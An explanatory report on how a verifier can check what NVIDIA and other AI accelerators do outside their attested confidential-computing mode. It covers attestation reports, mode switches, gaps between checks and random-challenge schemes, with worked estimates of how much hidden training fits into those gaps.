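# How a verifier can learn what AI accelerators do outside their attested confidential mode

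## What is an accelerator's confidential mode, and who decides when it is on?

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. Encryption already protects data in storage and in transit, but programs normally need unencrypted data to run, and anyone who administers the machine can then read or alter it. Confidential computing uses the hardware to block this access, and the same hardware produces signed evidence of its state. NVIDIA describes its H100, a data-centre GPU, as the first GPU to support the technique. The intended customers were companies with data to protect, but the signed evidence also looks useful for checking what a company or government does with its own accelerators (chips built for AI computation).

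Suppose an owner, the party that holds and runs the accelerators, has promised to use a server of eight GPUs only for declared work, and a verifier who does not trust the owner checks the promise. On Monday and again on Friday, the verifier asks each GPU for a signed report of its state. Both times, the reports are valid and show genuine chips, approved firmware and confidential mode on. The verifier cannot tell from these reports whether the owner left the mode on all week or switched it off on Monday evening, trained an undeclared model for three days and switched it back on before Friday's check, because the signatures are genuine in either case. The time between the reports is an attestation gap, a period for which the verifier has no trustworthy evidence of the chips' mode or work. The three days of training would be an unmeasured workload.

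### What a signed report rests on

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that nobody outside can read its data or interfere with its code. On server processors, it is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a complete computer implemented in software, and several can share one physical host. The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system and administrators never hold. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how NVIDIA extends this protection to a GPU, because the company has published few specifications for the system.

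A GPU is an attached device, and the processor keeps attached devices out of the confidential virtual machine's memory. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, therefore agrees session keys with the GPU, and the two exchange encrypted data and commands through a shared buffer. Data inside the GPU is unencrypted because the compute units work on plaintext, so a hardware firewall blocks the host from accessing it. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read the H100's entire window of control registers from the host, which took about 4.2 million reads of four bytes each. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 reads returned a non-zero value. NVIDIA has not documented what those registers do, and the researchers called on the company to explain them.

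The owner's host can see very little of a GPU in confidential mode, so evidence about the chip has to come from the chip. As it starts up, the GPU takes measurements, which are cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of firmware, software or settings. In a procedure called attestation, the GPU puts its measurements into a report on request and signs it, and the recipient checks the signature and compares the contents with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The request includes a nonce, a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

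The signature is only as trustworthy as the root of trust, the hardware component whose keys and first code everything else relies on. NVIDIA burns a different private key into fuses on each H100, and a chain of certificates connects that key to NVIDIA's certificate authority. A valid signature lets the verifier conclude that a particular, genuine chip was in the reported state at about the time of the request. Signatures requested on Monday and Friday don't establish what state the chip was in between those requests.

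### The states of an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA gives the H100 three states. In CC-Off, the chip works as an ordinary GPU without the special protections, and administrators on the host can read and change its registers and memory. CC-On is the full confidential mode. All the firewalls are up, and the chip disables its performance counters, which programmers use to see how busy each part of a GPU is. NVIDIA disables them because an attacker could use them as a side channel to infer something about a tenant's work. This protects the tenant, but it also leaves a verifier without the ordinary record of the chip's activity in the one mode that comes with a passing report about its configuration.

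The third state, CC-DevTools or developer-tools mode, lets programmers find out why their code runs slowly under confidential computing. It follows the same software paths as confidential mode, but with the security protections off and the counters on. According to the August release notes for NVIDIA's trusted computing software (NVIDIA, 2025), a GPU that starts in this mode is clearly identifiable and fails attestation. It can still compute, so an owner could use either this mode or CC-Off to run something unmeasured, and a verifier should treat time in both the same way.

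Large models need more than one GPU, but confidential mode on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, gives each confidential virtual machine only one. NVIDIA added a separate mode for its eight-GPU Hopper servers, called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches that link them to one confidential virtual machine. (PCIe is the standard connection between a processor and its devices.) Traffic between the processor and the GPUs remains encrypted, but traffic among the GPUs, which uses NVIDIA's faster NVLink connection, is unencrypted. NVIDIA says this is for performance. Because the switches carry unencrypted data, attestation has to cover their configuration as well as the GPUs' configuration. Profiling tools do not work in this mode either.

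The arrangement is simpler on the newer Blackwell generation. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* explains that Blackwell GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic, so a tenant no longer has to trust the switches, and that the ordinary "on" setting works for one GPU or several.

### How the setting changes

Gu and colleagues report that the mode is a setting stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, which keeps its contents without power. A new value takes effect only after the next reset. NVIDIA provides two ways to change the setting: a software tool on the host, which sends the instruction over PCIe, and the server's baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to run the machine remotely. In a large cluster, NVIDIA's cluster software lets an administrator set a default mode for the whole cluster or an exception for a single server,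 then applies the change and resets the GPUs. After an administrator switches confidential mode off, the new state can take a minute or two to show, which is a very short time compared with the four days in the opening case.

To turn on confidential mode, the host requests it and triggers a reset of the GPU. The GPU's firmware then wipes the chip's memory and internal state and raises the firewall before opening the PCIe connection. Programs can start once the driver in the tenant's virtual machine has set up its encrypted session and obtained the attestation report. When the tenant leaves, the host resets the GPU again, and the firmware wipes it again. In an operations guide published in late 2025, NVIDIA (2025) warns that the session keys disappear when the driver shuts down, and that the GPU cannot begin another session until a reset has scrubbed it. Users who want to avoid this must keep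 the driver loaded even when they have no work to run.

The wipe is essential for successive tenants because it prevents each from finding anything the other left in memory. It also erases the weights and data from whatever an owner ran with the mode off, so an inspection of the GPU's memory after it restarts in confidential mode would find no trace of that work. The owner loses little, because anyone training a model already saves copies to disk at intervals and can save one more before the reset.

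Confidential mode also does not guarantee that anyone has looked at an attestation report. In that mode, the driver blocks all work until someone marks the GPU as ready. NVIDIA's attestation software does this after a successful check, but according to NVIDIA's August 2025 notes, users can also do it by hand. In developer-tools mode, the chip is marked ready from the start. A tenant who skipped the check would harm only itself, so there was no reason to forbid it. An owner working on its own machines is its own tenant, so it can skip the check too.

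A verifier can also learn little about a GPU's neighbours from that GPU's report. NVIDIA's introduction to the H100 includes a diagram of a four-GPU server with one GPU in CC-Off and the other three in confidential mode. But NVIDIA's confidential containers architecture, a packaged way of running protected workloads in clusters, supports only servers on which every GPU is in confidential mode, according to its *Release Notes*. This seems to be a condition of support, and NVIDIA does not describe it as enforced by the hardware, so a verifier would need a report from every GPU.

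### Why the choice lies with the owner

NVIDIA built confidential mode for tenants who rent someone else's machine. For example, NVIDIA reports that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for a phone or laptop, now uses Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode on Google Cloud. Apple is the tenant, and Google operates the hardware. Apple needs to know that a GPU is in the right state before users' data reaches it, but doesn't need to know what that GPU did earlier for Google or another customer.

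The procedure fits that need because secrets, such as the keys that unlock a model, enter the virtual machine only after a successful check. NVIDIA's 2026 post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes this check as "typically a one-time startup event". If the operator later turns the mode off, the reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory, so the tenant loses a service but none of its secrets. This is consistent with the threat model, the list of attacks that a design is supposed to withstand, that Gu and colleagues describe. The attacker can control the host, install new firmware on the GPU, and move a GPU from one virtual machine to another or pull it out of the server. The threat model excludes availability. Whoever controls the host can refuse service at any time, and the designers did not try to prevent it.

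On this view, turning confidential mode off causes at worst an outage, so there was no security reason to take that control away from the operator, and there were good commercial reasons not to. Many customers do not want the mode, which reduces speed somewhat and rules out certain functions. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes list GPUDirect RDMA as one of these functions. It lets a network card exchange data directly with a GPU's memory, and large training clusters commonly use it. An operator that serves some customers who want the mode and others who don't has to be able to change modes, and the design lets it do so without anyone else's permission.

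A verifier checking that same operator has no data on the GPU to protect. It wants to know whether the chip spent any time in another state since the last check, and what it did then, which a tenant can safely ignore. The reset that reassures the tenant also removes evidence of that activity. The verifier most needs to hear about an outage, which the tenant's threat model leaves out. NVIDIA recommends regular attestation as good practice, but this is advice to users about their own workloads and doesn't oblige an owner to answer to an outsider between reports.

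NVIDIA now documents three forms of deployment. In two of them, a confidential virtual machine or a similar container isolates the work from the host's privileged software. The third, a newer arrangement meant for AI labs and model providers on dedicated hosts, also gives the tenant control of the host, and the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted". This suits a lab that wants to keep its model weights from the owner of the data center it rents. It is less useful to a verifier than the other two, because a verifier checking the lab would have to rely on the lab's own administrators.

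### Which accelerators offer the mode in late 2026

NVIDIA has announced general availability of Protected PCIe, the multi-GPU configuration of confidential mode, for eight-GPU H100 and H200 servers. In a 2026 conference paper, Gu and colleagues report testing a single GPU because their eight-GPU H100 server did not support the multi-GPU configuration. That limitation was specific to their server, which ran older firmware than NVIDIA requires for Protected PCIe.

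Blackwell did have this limit for a time. The August 2025 notes allow only one B200 GPU per confidential virtual machine and describe the restriction as temporary. The later confidential containers release supports one or more B200 GPUs, and NVIDIA's 2026 post gives a maximum of eight GPUs for B200 and B300 servers, with encrypted NVLink between them. The RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell card for servers, has single-GPU support.

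A large training run on 8,000 GPUs would span a thousand eight-GPU servers, and a verifier would have to connect a thousand sets of reports. There would be fewer sets if each covered a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs from the generation after Blackwell, as a single security domain, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection among them. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production, but Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, still lists it as "expected" in its supported hardware. These claims come from sellers and the trade press, and rack-scale protection has not yet had the kind of outside testing that Gu and colleagues did on the H100.

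Super Protocol is the only source on the earlier racks, the GB200 and GB300 NVL72. It says that "Confidential Bare Metal" was announced on 21 October 2026, and that under it tenants must build and secure the host's operating system and everything above it. If that is right, the arrangement for these racks resembles NVIDIA's arrangement for AI labs, and a verifier should expect the same difficulty with them.

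Google's brief on its Private AI Compute service describes a hardened platform for its own accelerators, called TPUs. The platform is available from the sixth TPU generation (Trillium), and Google describes its security as "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment). Only attested workloads run on its trusted nodes, and the nodes attest to one another before they exchange user data. Because Google both designs and operates TPUs, a verifier checking Google would depend on a root of trust that Google built. It is less clear whether AMD's and Huawei's accelerators have a comparable mode. NVIDIA's and Google's documents don't discuss those chips, so they aren't evidence either way.

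### Keys and packaging

Every inference from a report depends on the owner not having the chip's private keys. According to NVIDIA, software, firmware and the host can never access the signing key in the fuses. The H100 does not encrypt the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and NVIDIA relies on the packaging to protect it from everyday physical attack tools. Gu and colleagues exclude more determined attacks from the threat model, such as opening the package to probe the wiring or the memory. Modern packages have dense layers of connections, so cutting into a package carries a high risk of destroying the chip.

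A cloud customer can accept that assumption without much worry, since few operators would wreck expensive GPUs to read one customer's data. The assumption is riskier when the owner is the suspect, because the owner has the chips to itself for years, and a government could afford to ruin many of them while learning to extract a key. With a chip's key, the owner could sign a report showing any state it liked, and Monday's and Friday's reports would be no more reliable than the owner's word. Keys differ from chip to chip, so the owner would have to repeat the extraction for every GPU whose reports it wanted to forge. The processor is also a risk. Gu and colleagues list published attacks on confidential virtual machines from both AMD and Intel, and a compromised virtual machine undermines the protection of the GPU attached to it.

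The owner in the opening case changed a setting that NVIDIA let it change, and reset the machine twice. It could do this even if the keys were secret and the packages unopened.

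## What does an attestation report leave out?

Suppose the owner in the opening case finishes its hidden training on Thursday evening and restarts the GPUs in confidential mode. Friday's reports will still pass every check. The reason lies in what the verifier checks and which facts a GPU puts into its report.

### From the nonce to the result

The verifier generates a nonce and sends it to the owner's server, where software in the confidential virtual machine passes it to the GPU. The GPU adds the nonce to its report and signs the report, according to *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting AI work across processors and GPUs. In NVIDIA's usual arrangement, the program that checks the report runs inside the same virtual machine, because it checks the report on the tenant's behalf. Here the owner controls that virtual machine, so an outside verifier has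 to generate the nonce and check the report on its own computer.

The verifier starts by checking certificates, which are signed statements that each tie a public key to its holder. Gu and colleagues found a chain of five behind each H100 report. The GPU supplies the Attestation Certificate, which holds the public key for checking the report's signature, and the Device Identity Certificate, which identifies the individual chip. NVIDIA's driver supplies the Provisioner, Model and Root certificates. The verifier replaces the driver's Root Certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. The verifier then checks the signatures along the chain and asks an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. If someone extracted a chip's key, NVIDIA could presumably revoke that chip's certificate, but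 only after learning of the extraction.

As the GPU starts up, it derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses its fused key to sign a certificate for it. The GPU signs reports with the attestation key rather than the fused key, so the signature depends on both the chip and the firmware it started with.

The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a measurement type, a size, and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, firmware that the GPU runs as it starts. The verifier uses these versions to download the matching reference files from NVIDIA, checks the files' signatures, and compiles a list of allowed values. It then compares the measurements with the list, and a single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

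If every check succeeds, the verifier has good evidence that a genuine NVIDIA GPU was in confidential mode with approved firmware. The GPU must have signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce and before the reply arrived, so if the exchange took two seconds, the verifier knows the GPU's state at some moment within those two seconds.

### How far back a report reaches

The verifier can also infer the GPU's mode for some time before the report, because a change of mode takes effect only when the GPU resets. A GPU that is in confidential mode on Friday has been in that mode since its last reset. If the verifier knew that the last reset happened before Monday's check, Friday's report would show that the GPU had been in confidential mode the whole week. In the opening case the last reset happened on Thursday evening, so the report is evidence of the GPU's mode for less than a day.

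To use this argument, the verifier needs to know when the GPU last reset. Gu and colleagues do not mention a reset count, an uptime or a history of earlier modes in the report, and neither do NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes or the notes NVIDIA (2024) published when it formally released the H100's confidential mode. One of the report's 64 records could still, in principle, hold something relevant, because Gu and colleagues describe them only in general terms. A running count would fit badly among them, though, because the verifier compares the records with fixed reference values and a count would keep changing. A later section considers some other attestation standards that define fields for reset counts.

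It is also unclear whether a GPU outside confidential mode can attest at all. NVIDIA's two sets of notes describe attestation as part of the protected modes and give no procedure for a GPU in CC-Off. A verifier who sends a nonce to such a GPU should expect no valid report, the same result as from a broken or unplugged GPU. The deadline for a reply is important because switching modes takes only minutes, so an owner with an hour to respond could save its work, switch the mode and produce a valid report in time.

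### Three things called "debug"

Documents on attestation use "debug" for three separate things, and a verifier has to look for each in a different place.

The GPU's developer-tools mode is mainly for profiling, or measuring where a program spends its time. According to NVIDIA's February 2024 notes, several profiling tools work with the H100's confidential computing software, but ordinary debugging, such as pausing a program with the company's cuda-gdb tool, does not. NVIDIA states in both sets of notes that a GPU started in this mode fails attestation. A verifier who requests attestation while the GPU is in this mode would therefore get positive evidence that it is unprotected, which is more than CC-Off seems to offer. But after a reset into confidential mode the GPU passes again, and NVIDIA documents no trace of the earlier state.

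Intel's and AMD's technologies for confidential virtual machines both let whoever starts a machine permit debugging, and the host can then read memory that would otherwise be closed to it. This setting appears in the report that the processor signs about the virtual machine, but the GPU signs a separate report. A GPU attached to a debuggable virtual machine could therefore be in full confidential mode and pass every check in its own report. This is a serious problem because, as Gu and colleagues explain, the virtual machine holds the code and data before they go to the GPU and has the privileges to configure the GPU. The verifier has to collect both reports and reject any virtual machine that permits debugging.

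Hardware debug access operates at the lowest level of the three. Chip makers build in test connections that let engineers halt a chip's internal processors and inspect or change their contents, and they normally lock these connections before sale. An owner who could unlock them might be able to change a GPU's state after it had taken its measurements. Neither Gu and colleagues nor NVIDIA's release notes describe a field for hardware debug access in the GPU's report, so a verifier should again assume "none documented". The assumption that nobody has broken the chip's keys does not fully cover this case, because someone with debug access might not need the keys. They could let the chip sign a report as usual while running something that the report does not describe.

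### Where unmeasured work can fit

The owner in the opening case hid its work by leaving confidential mode for a while. An owner can also hide work without leaving the mode. Suppose a second owner keeps its GPUs in confidential mode all year and passes a check every Friday. On Monday it shuts down the virtual machine that runs its declared work, starts another with different software, and trains an undeclared model there. On Thursday it brings back the declared machine. The GPUs' firmware and settings stay the same throughout, so even a GPU report requested on Wednesday would pass. The processor's report on the virtual machine would probably reveal the switch, because the new machine would have different measurements, but only if the verifier requested it while the new machine was running.

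This kind of hidden work is in one respect harder to detect than work done in CC-Off, because confidential mode shields undeclared work as well as declared work.

The owner can even load new code into a virtual machine that has already passed its check, without restarting it. Schambach and colleagues point out that the processor's report on a confidential virtual machine contains measurements taken as the machine boots. Many clusters use Kubernetes, a system for running software across a large number of machines, and they describe how a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to enter a running confidential virtual machine with full privileges. They were worried that the administrator would steal a customer's data, but a verifier would worry that an owner could use the same command to start an undeclared training run on a machine whose boot measurements were as expected.

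The GPU does not close this gap, because its programs arrive from the virtual machine after start-up. Gu and colleagues found that one of the GPU's security processors can check commands against a key it shares with the virtual machine. A successful check shows that the commands came from that virtual machine unaltered, but not whether they belong to a declared model. A verifier who asked for reports every minute could catch a change of mode, but would still get a passing GPU report during this kind of hidden run.

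### Why the report covers firmware and not the model

NVIDIA can publish reference values for its firmware because it writes the firmware and releases a limited number of versions. Nobody could publish them for a model in training, because its weights change at every step. The hash of the weights changes too, so there is no expected value to compare it with. Training code is also hard to check this way. One common way of using PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models, is to send each operation to the accelerator as soon as it comes up, so the full program is not on the chip at the time of the report.

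A tenant does not need such a measurement, because it wrote or chose the code it runs. It would also prefer that outsiders not hold a reference list of its models.

Schambach and colleagues' EnclaveX system shows how far measuring running software could go. It adds a module to the operating system of the confidential virtual machine. The processor's boot measurements cover the firmware, and the boot process extends the chain of checks to the operating system and the module. The module requests the GPU's attestation and sends the results for both the GPU and the virtual machine to a separate service. If the results are acceptable, the service gives the module a signing key. Later, while an AI application is running, the module hashes it and sends the signed hash to the service. The service compares the hash with a policy and releases decryption keys only if they match.

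A system like this could show a verifier which application was running as well as which machine it was running on. But the hash identifies a program, and a general-purpose training program could have the same hash whichever model and data the owner gave it. More importantly, the user writes the policy, and the penalty for running an unapproved program is that the service withholds the keys. An owner training on its own unencrypted data would not need them. For verification, the verifier would have to control or at least approve the policy, and something would have to stop unapproved programs from running.

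Such measurement seems to add little overhead. In tests of inference (running a trained model) with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200, Schambach and colleagues found no measurable slowdown from their additions compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine. The confidential set-up itself had a throughput overhead of 35.0% to 62.8% compared with an ordinary virtual machine on the same GPU. The overhead was smallest when the GPU handled many requests at once. These results come from one GPU and a fairly small model, and may not carry over to large training runs. But they suggest that an honest owner could have a strong commercial reason to turn confidential mode off, so a verifier should expect to find gaps unrelated to cheating.

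Another approach is to have the accelerator check each list of tasks before running it. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) prototyped this at Huawei's research centre in Zurich by changing the firmware of the company's Ascend 910A. The chip receives an AI model as a series of tasks, such as copying data or multiplying two matrices, and each task points to a small program in the chip's memory. The researchers wanted to stop a malicious host from adding a task, such as one that copies the model's weights to somewhere the host can read them.

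Their method uses message authentication codes, which are short tags that only someone with a shared secret key can compute. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. The company that supplies the model encrypts the weights and the small programs, and computes a tag over the programs in their correct order.
2. The host loads the encrypted model onto the chip, draws up the list of tasks, and tells the party that supplies the data where in memory each program will be.
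3. The data supplier returns tags that cover those addresses and the expected order of the programs.
4. When the host tells the chip to start, the chip first cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory. It then checks that the addresses in the task list match the tags.
5. The chip decrypts the programs and checks each one and their order. It decrypts the weights and runs the model only if everything matches.

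A comparison in the paper lists NVIDIA's H100 as having a hardware root of trust, secure boot and remote attestation, but not attestation of tasks. The prototype blocks debugging commands, including those for profiling and inspecting memory. It slowed inference by 0.91% for a model with 125 million parameters and by 0.028% for one with 8 billion.

Attesting tasks would give a verifier much more detail than a GPU report does, because the evidence would cover the operations themselves. But Dhar and colleagues designed the system for a model supplier and a data supplier who distrust each other and the cloud provider. An owner who fills all three roles can approve any list of tasks, so the verifier would need to hold one of the keys or receive a trustworthy record of every list the chip accepted. The system is also a research prototype on modified firmware, so it doesn't show that Huawei sells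 accelerators with this feature. A chip running its ordinary firmware would not perform these checks.

### Proof that nothing else ran

Even a perfect record of a declared task covers only that task, so measuring the task better would not reveal what else the hardware did. Suppose an owner proves beyond doubt that a GPU spent 20 of the 96 hours between noon on Monday and noon on Friday on a declared training run. A verifier still could not tell from this proof what the GPU did in the other 76 hours.

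*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published at Oxford in July 2025, explains that verifiable computing, an existing family of techniques, can prove that a computation took place but not that no other operations did. A verifier would like a system that lets the owner show what its machines did "exactly and completely" while keeping the details secret. Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that does this, although they think states could come close with existing hardware.

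It is harder to show that no undeclared computation happened than to show that a declared one did, partly for a logical reason. The owner needs only one good piece of evidence for a declared computation, but to rule out undeclared ones it needs evidence about every chip at every moment when something could have run. Harack and colleagues give the example of a state that can prove it has a certain AI capability by demonstrating it, but would struggle to prove that it lacks one. They note that verifiers deal with this problem in three ways. Verifiers build the process around declarations, which are limited in number and make definite claims. They look separately for omissions and inconsistencies. They can also use the fact that computing power is finite, since the more of it the owner accounts for, the less is left for anything else.

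In the scheme that Harack and colleagues propose, confidential computing can produce cryptographic commitments to the code and data in each computation. These commitments are short strings that let the owner prove later that it has revealed the true originals. The scheme also includes inspections of the data centre's hardware, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a controlled boundary around the site. These extra measures would make a claim about all the computation at the site believable, because without them an owner could produce flawless commitments for its declared work and none for the rest.

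*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, divides the verifier's job along the same line. The verifier must first check that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules, which involves checking that the owner produced its models and outputs as it claims and that the models, data and code have the required properties. The verifier must also check that there are no undeclared uses, by accounting for the use of known data centres and establishing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

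Attestation reports mostly help with declared work. A GPU report shows that a declared run could have taken place on a protected machine, and measurements of software or tasks would add evidence about the run itself. The attestation gap is part of the problem of accounting for known data centres. Hidden data centres are a separate problem, because a verifier cannot send a nonce to a chip it does not know about. Baker and colleagues think security features in AI chips could eventually help with all of these tasks, for instance by making chips log traces of their activity. But they say this approach has unsolved technical problems, and they expect that owners will probably be able to get around it until there is substantial progress. Their paper had not been through formal peer review.

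### How much computation fits into the gap?

How much this matters depends on what an owner could do with the missing time. A training run of 10^25 operations is a useful benchmark because the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computation than that poses a systemic risk.

Assume that each H100-class chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second. This is about 40% of the chip's advertised peak for the 16-bit arithmetic that is common in training, and it allows for time lost to communication and other delays. With 86,400 seconds in a day, 10,000 chips perform

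10,000 × (4×10^14) × 86,400 ≈ 3.5×10^23 operations a day.

At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 29 days, or 8% of a year. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of chips.

| Number of chips | Operations a day | Time for 10^25 operations | Share of a year's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8×10^20 | 99 years | – |
| 1,000 | 3.5×10^22 | 289 days | 79% |
| 10,000 | 3.5×10^23 | 29 days | 8% |
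| 100,000 | 3.5×10^24 | 2.9 days | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5×10^25 | 7 hours | 0.08% |

The single server in the opening case is therefore not much of a threat by this measure. Its three hidden days produced about 8×10^20 operations, roughly 1/12,000 of what the run requires. A gap of the same length across 100,000 chips would be enough for the whole run. The verifier needs more complete evidence from owners with more chips. To rule out one hidden run of this size in a year, it must account for more than 92% of what 10,000 chips could have done, or more than 99.2% for 100,000 chips. A later section covers whether evidence from outside the chip could support compute accounting that precise.

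The missing 8% could be spread across the year instead of falling in a single month. An owner with 10,000 chips could use all of them outside confidential mode for a little under two hours every night, saving its progress each time and restarting them in confidential mode before morning. It would lose some time to the restarts, but a verifier who asked for reports every day at noon would find nothing wrong all year. This works less well for an owner with 100,000 chips who wants only one such run, because the run would need only about 11 minutes a night and the restarts would take up a good part of that.

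The owner could also set aside 8% of its chips for the whole year. For 10,000 chips, this means 800, or 100 servers with eight chips each. The total computation is the same as using all the chips for 29 days, apart from differences in efficiency, but the owner waits a year for its model instead of a month.

The two patterns call for different checks. Suppose the hidden work runs in CC-Off, and the owner must respond to a request for reports at once and cannot predict when it will come. If 800 of 10,000 chips are in CC-Off all year, the verifier can find them on any day by requesting a report from every chip. Even a random sample of 50 chips has about a 98% chance of including at least one of the 800. If instead all 10,000 chips are in CC-Off for 8% of the year, a check at one random moment has only an 8% chance of finding them in that mode, however many chips it covers, because they are all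 in the same state. Twelve checks at independent random times over the year would have about a 63% chance of finding them in CC-Off at least once. If the fleet had 100,000 chips, all in CC-Off for 0.8% of the year, the same twelve checks would have only about a 9% chance.

To find the 800 chips, the verifier must also know that they exist. Harack and colleagues discuss a registry that would list every AI chip and its owner, and suggest that a well-protected private key in the hardware could identify each chip. With a complete registry, the verifier would notice that 800 chips had never produced a report and could ask to see them. If the owner had kept them off the registry, the verifier would not know to ask. Baker and colleagues describe this as the problem of hidden data centres or collections of chips.

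These odds apply only to work outside confidential mode. If the owner ran the same 10^25 operations in a virtual machine with the mode on, all 10,000 GPUs would return passing reports no matter how often the verifier asked. The verifier would also need evidence about the software for all 29 days.

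## Would continuous attestation close the gap?

The owner in the opening case could hide its work during the four days between reports, so an obvious remedy is to ask for evidence more often. Continuous attestation means collecting evidence so that the owner has no useful stretch of time outside confidential mode. The verifier can send challenges repeatedly and treat a missing reply as a warning, which shows that the chip was in confidential mode at each moment it replied. Alternatively, the verifier can place something in the chip that a reset would destroy, such as a secret number, and check later that the chip still has it. If it does, the chip did not reset in between, and because the mode cannot change without a reset, the chip stayed in the same mode for the whole period.

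### Pings and surprise checks

Harack and colleagues call frequent challenges "liveness pings". The verifier sends a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, and the hardware answers with its private key. The pings are meant to limit tampering by leaving the owner little time to disconnect the chip and modify it. They could also limit changes of mode, which require a reset that takes much longer than a few seconds. But each reply would have to state the mode, or use a key that the chip can reach only in confidential mode. A signature alone shows only that the chip is running, so if a GPU could also sign in CC-Off, the verifier would learn nothing about its mode.

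Pings work only if the owner doesn't have the chip's key. With a copy, the owner could have an ordinary computer answer every ping on time while the GPU trained a model in CC-Off. To support the assumption that the owner has no copy, Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could verify the supply chain and inspectors could watch the owner install the chips.

Baker and colleagues want frequent checks for a different reason. Their on-chip scheme relies on firmware that records what a chip does, so the firmware has to be present all the time, not only during checks. One option they list is to query the firmware at random times and require a fast reply. Random timing lets the verifier check much less often than every few seconds.

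### How often the verifier has to ask

Suppose switching modes takes two minutes in either direction, and the owner knows the verifier will send a challenge every hour on the hour. The owner can answer a challenge, leave confidential mode, work for 56 minutes, and return before the next one. This loses four minutes of work an hour, so with the 10,000 chips of the previous section, a hidden run of 10^25 operations would take 31 days instead of 29, and the owner would pass every check.

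If challenges come every T minutes on a known schedule, each interval leaves T − 4 minutes for hidden work, so the schedule closes the gap only if challenges are at most four minutes apart. Pings every few seconds are well within that limit, but an hourly check is nearly useless because it leaves 56 minutes for hidden work.

Random challenges work much better. Let λ be the average number of challenges per hour, and suppose that a challenge is equally likely at any moment, however recently the last one came. Divide an absence of d hours into n very short slices. The chance that a given slice contains no challenge is about 1 − λd/n, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − λd/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λd) as the slices get shorter. The verifier therefore catches the absence with probability

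1 − e^(−λd).

Splitting the absence into shorter ones does not help the owner. The chance of escaping a challenge during absences of d₁ and d₂ hours is e^(−λd₁) × e^(−λd₂), which equals e^(−λ(d₁ + d₂)), so only the total length matters. Leaving just after a challenge does not help either, because the next one could come a minute later.

If the verifier sends one challenge a day on average, λ = 1/24 per hour. If the owner's absences add up to 438 hours in a year, or 5% of the time, then λd = 18.25 and the owner's chance of escaping detection is roughly one in 84 million.

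That figure applies to a single chip, or to a fleet whose chips are all challenged at the same moment. It is less reassuring for very large fleets, which can do a lot of work in little time. A million chips could finish the 10^25-operation run in seven hours, and one simultaneous challenge a day would have only a 25% chance of falling in those hours. The verifier can fix this by challenging each chip at its own random time, which requires no extra challenges.

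| Number of chips | Length of the hidden run | Chance of catching it if all chips get one challenge a day together | Average wait for the first missed reply if each chip gets one a day separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | almost 100% | 9 seconds |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 25% | 0.09 seconds |

With separate challenges, the size of the fleet hardly affects the number of missed replies. The run takes about 290,000 chip-days however the owner divides it up, so one challenge per chip per day would lead to about 290,000 missed replies. Even one challenge per chip per year would lead to about 790. But in a fleet of a million chips, 790 is fewer than one reply in a thousand, and the verifier would have to distinguish these missed replies from ordinary faults, which a later section discusses.

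### The deadline for a reply

All these probabilities assume that the owner cannot switch back after a challenge arrives. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) describes malware on small devices that can watch the channel carrying attestation requests and erase itself as soon as it sees one, even if it did not know when to expect it. An owner can likewise see challenges arrive, because they reach its GPUs through its own network. If the deadline is long, the owner can then switch back and answer in time, as the previous section noted, so random timing achieves nothing.

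The deadline therefore has to be shorter than the fastest possible switch. NVIDIA's figure of a minute or two describes ordinary administration, and a strongly motivated owner might switch faster, so the verifier should measure the minimum itself. The verifier also should not assume that the owner needs time to save its work, because an owner that saves every half hour can abandon the hidden job at once and lose at most half an hour of training.

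A ten-second deadline would probably be safe, but it would rule out having a person approve each reply or carry it out of the building.

### A session that only a reset can end

An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode already has a session that ends when it resets. The driver and the GPU set it up with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard that lets devices prove their identity and exchange keys. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver and one of the GPU's internal processors agree on a master secret from which all the session keys derive. If the verifier could confirm on Friday that Monday's session was still running, it would know that the GPU had not left confidential mode in between.

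The problem is that the driver holds the other copy of the master secret. This works for a cloud customer, whose driver runs inside its own confidential virtual machine, where the host can't reach it. But an owner under verification runs both the host and the virtual machine. It could modify the driver to copy the secret out, reset the GPU, and have other software continue the session as if the GPU were still there. A heartbeat (a regular message confirming that the other side is still present) would not solve this, because it would confirm the GPU's presence only to the owner's driver, and the verifier would learn of it only through the owner.

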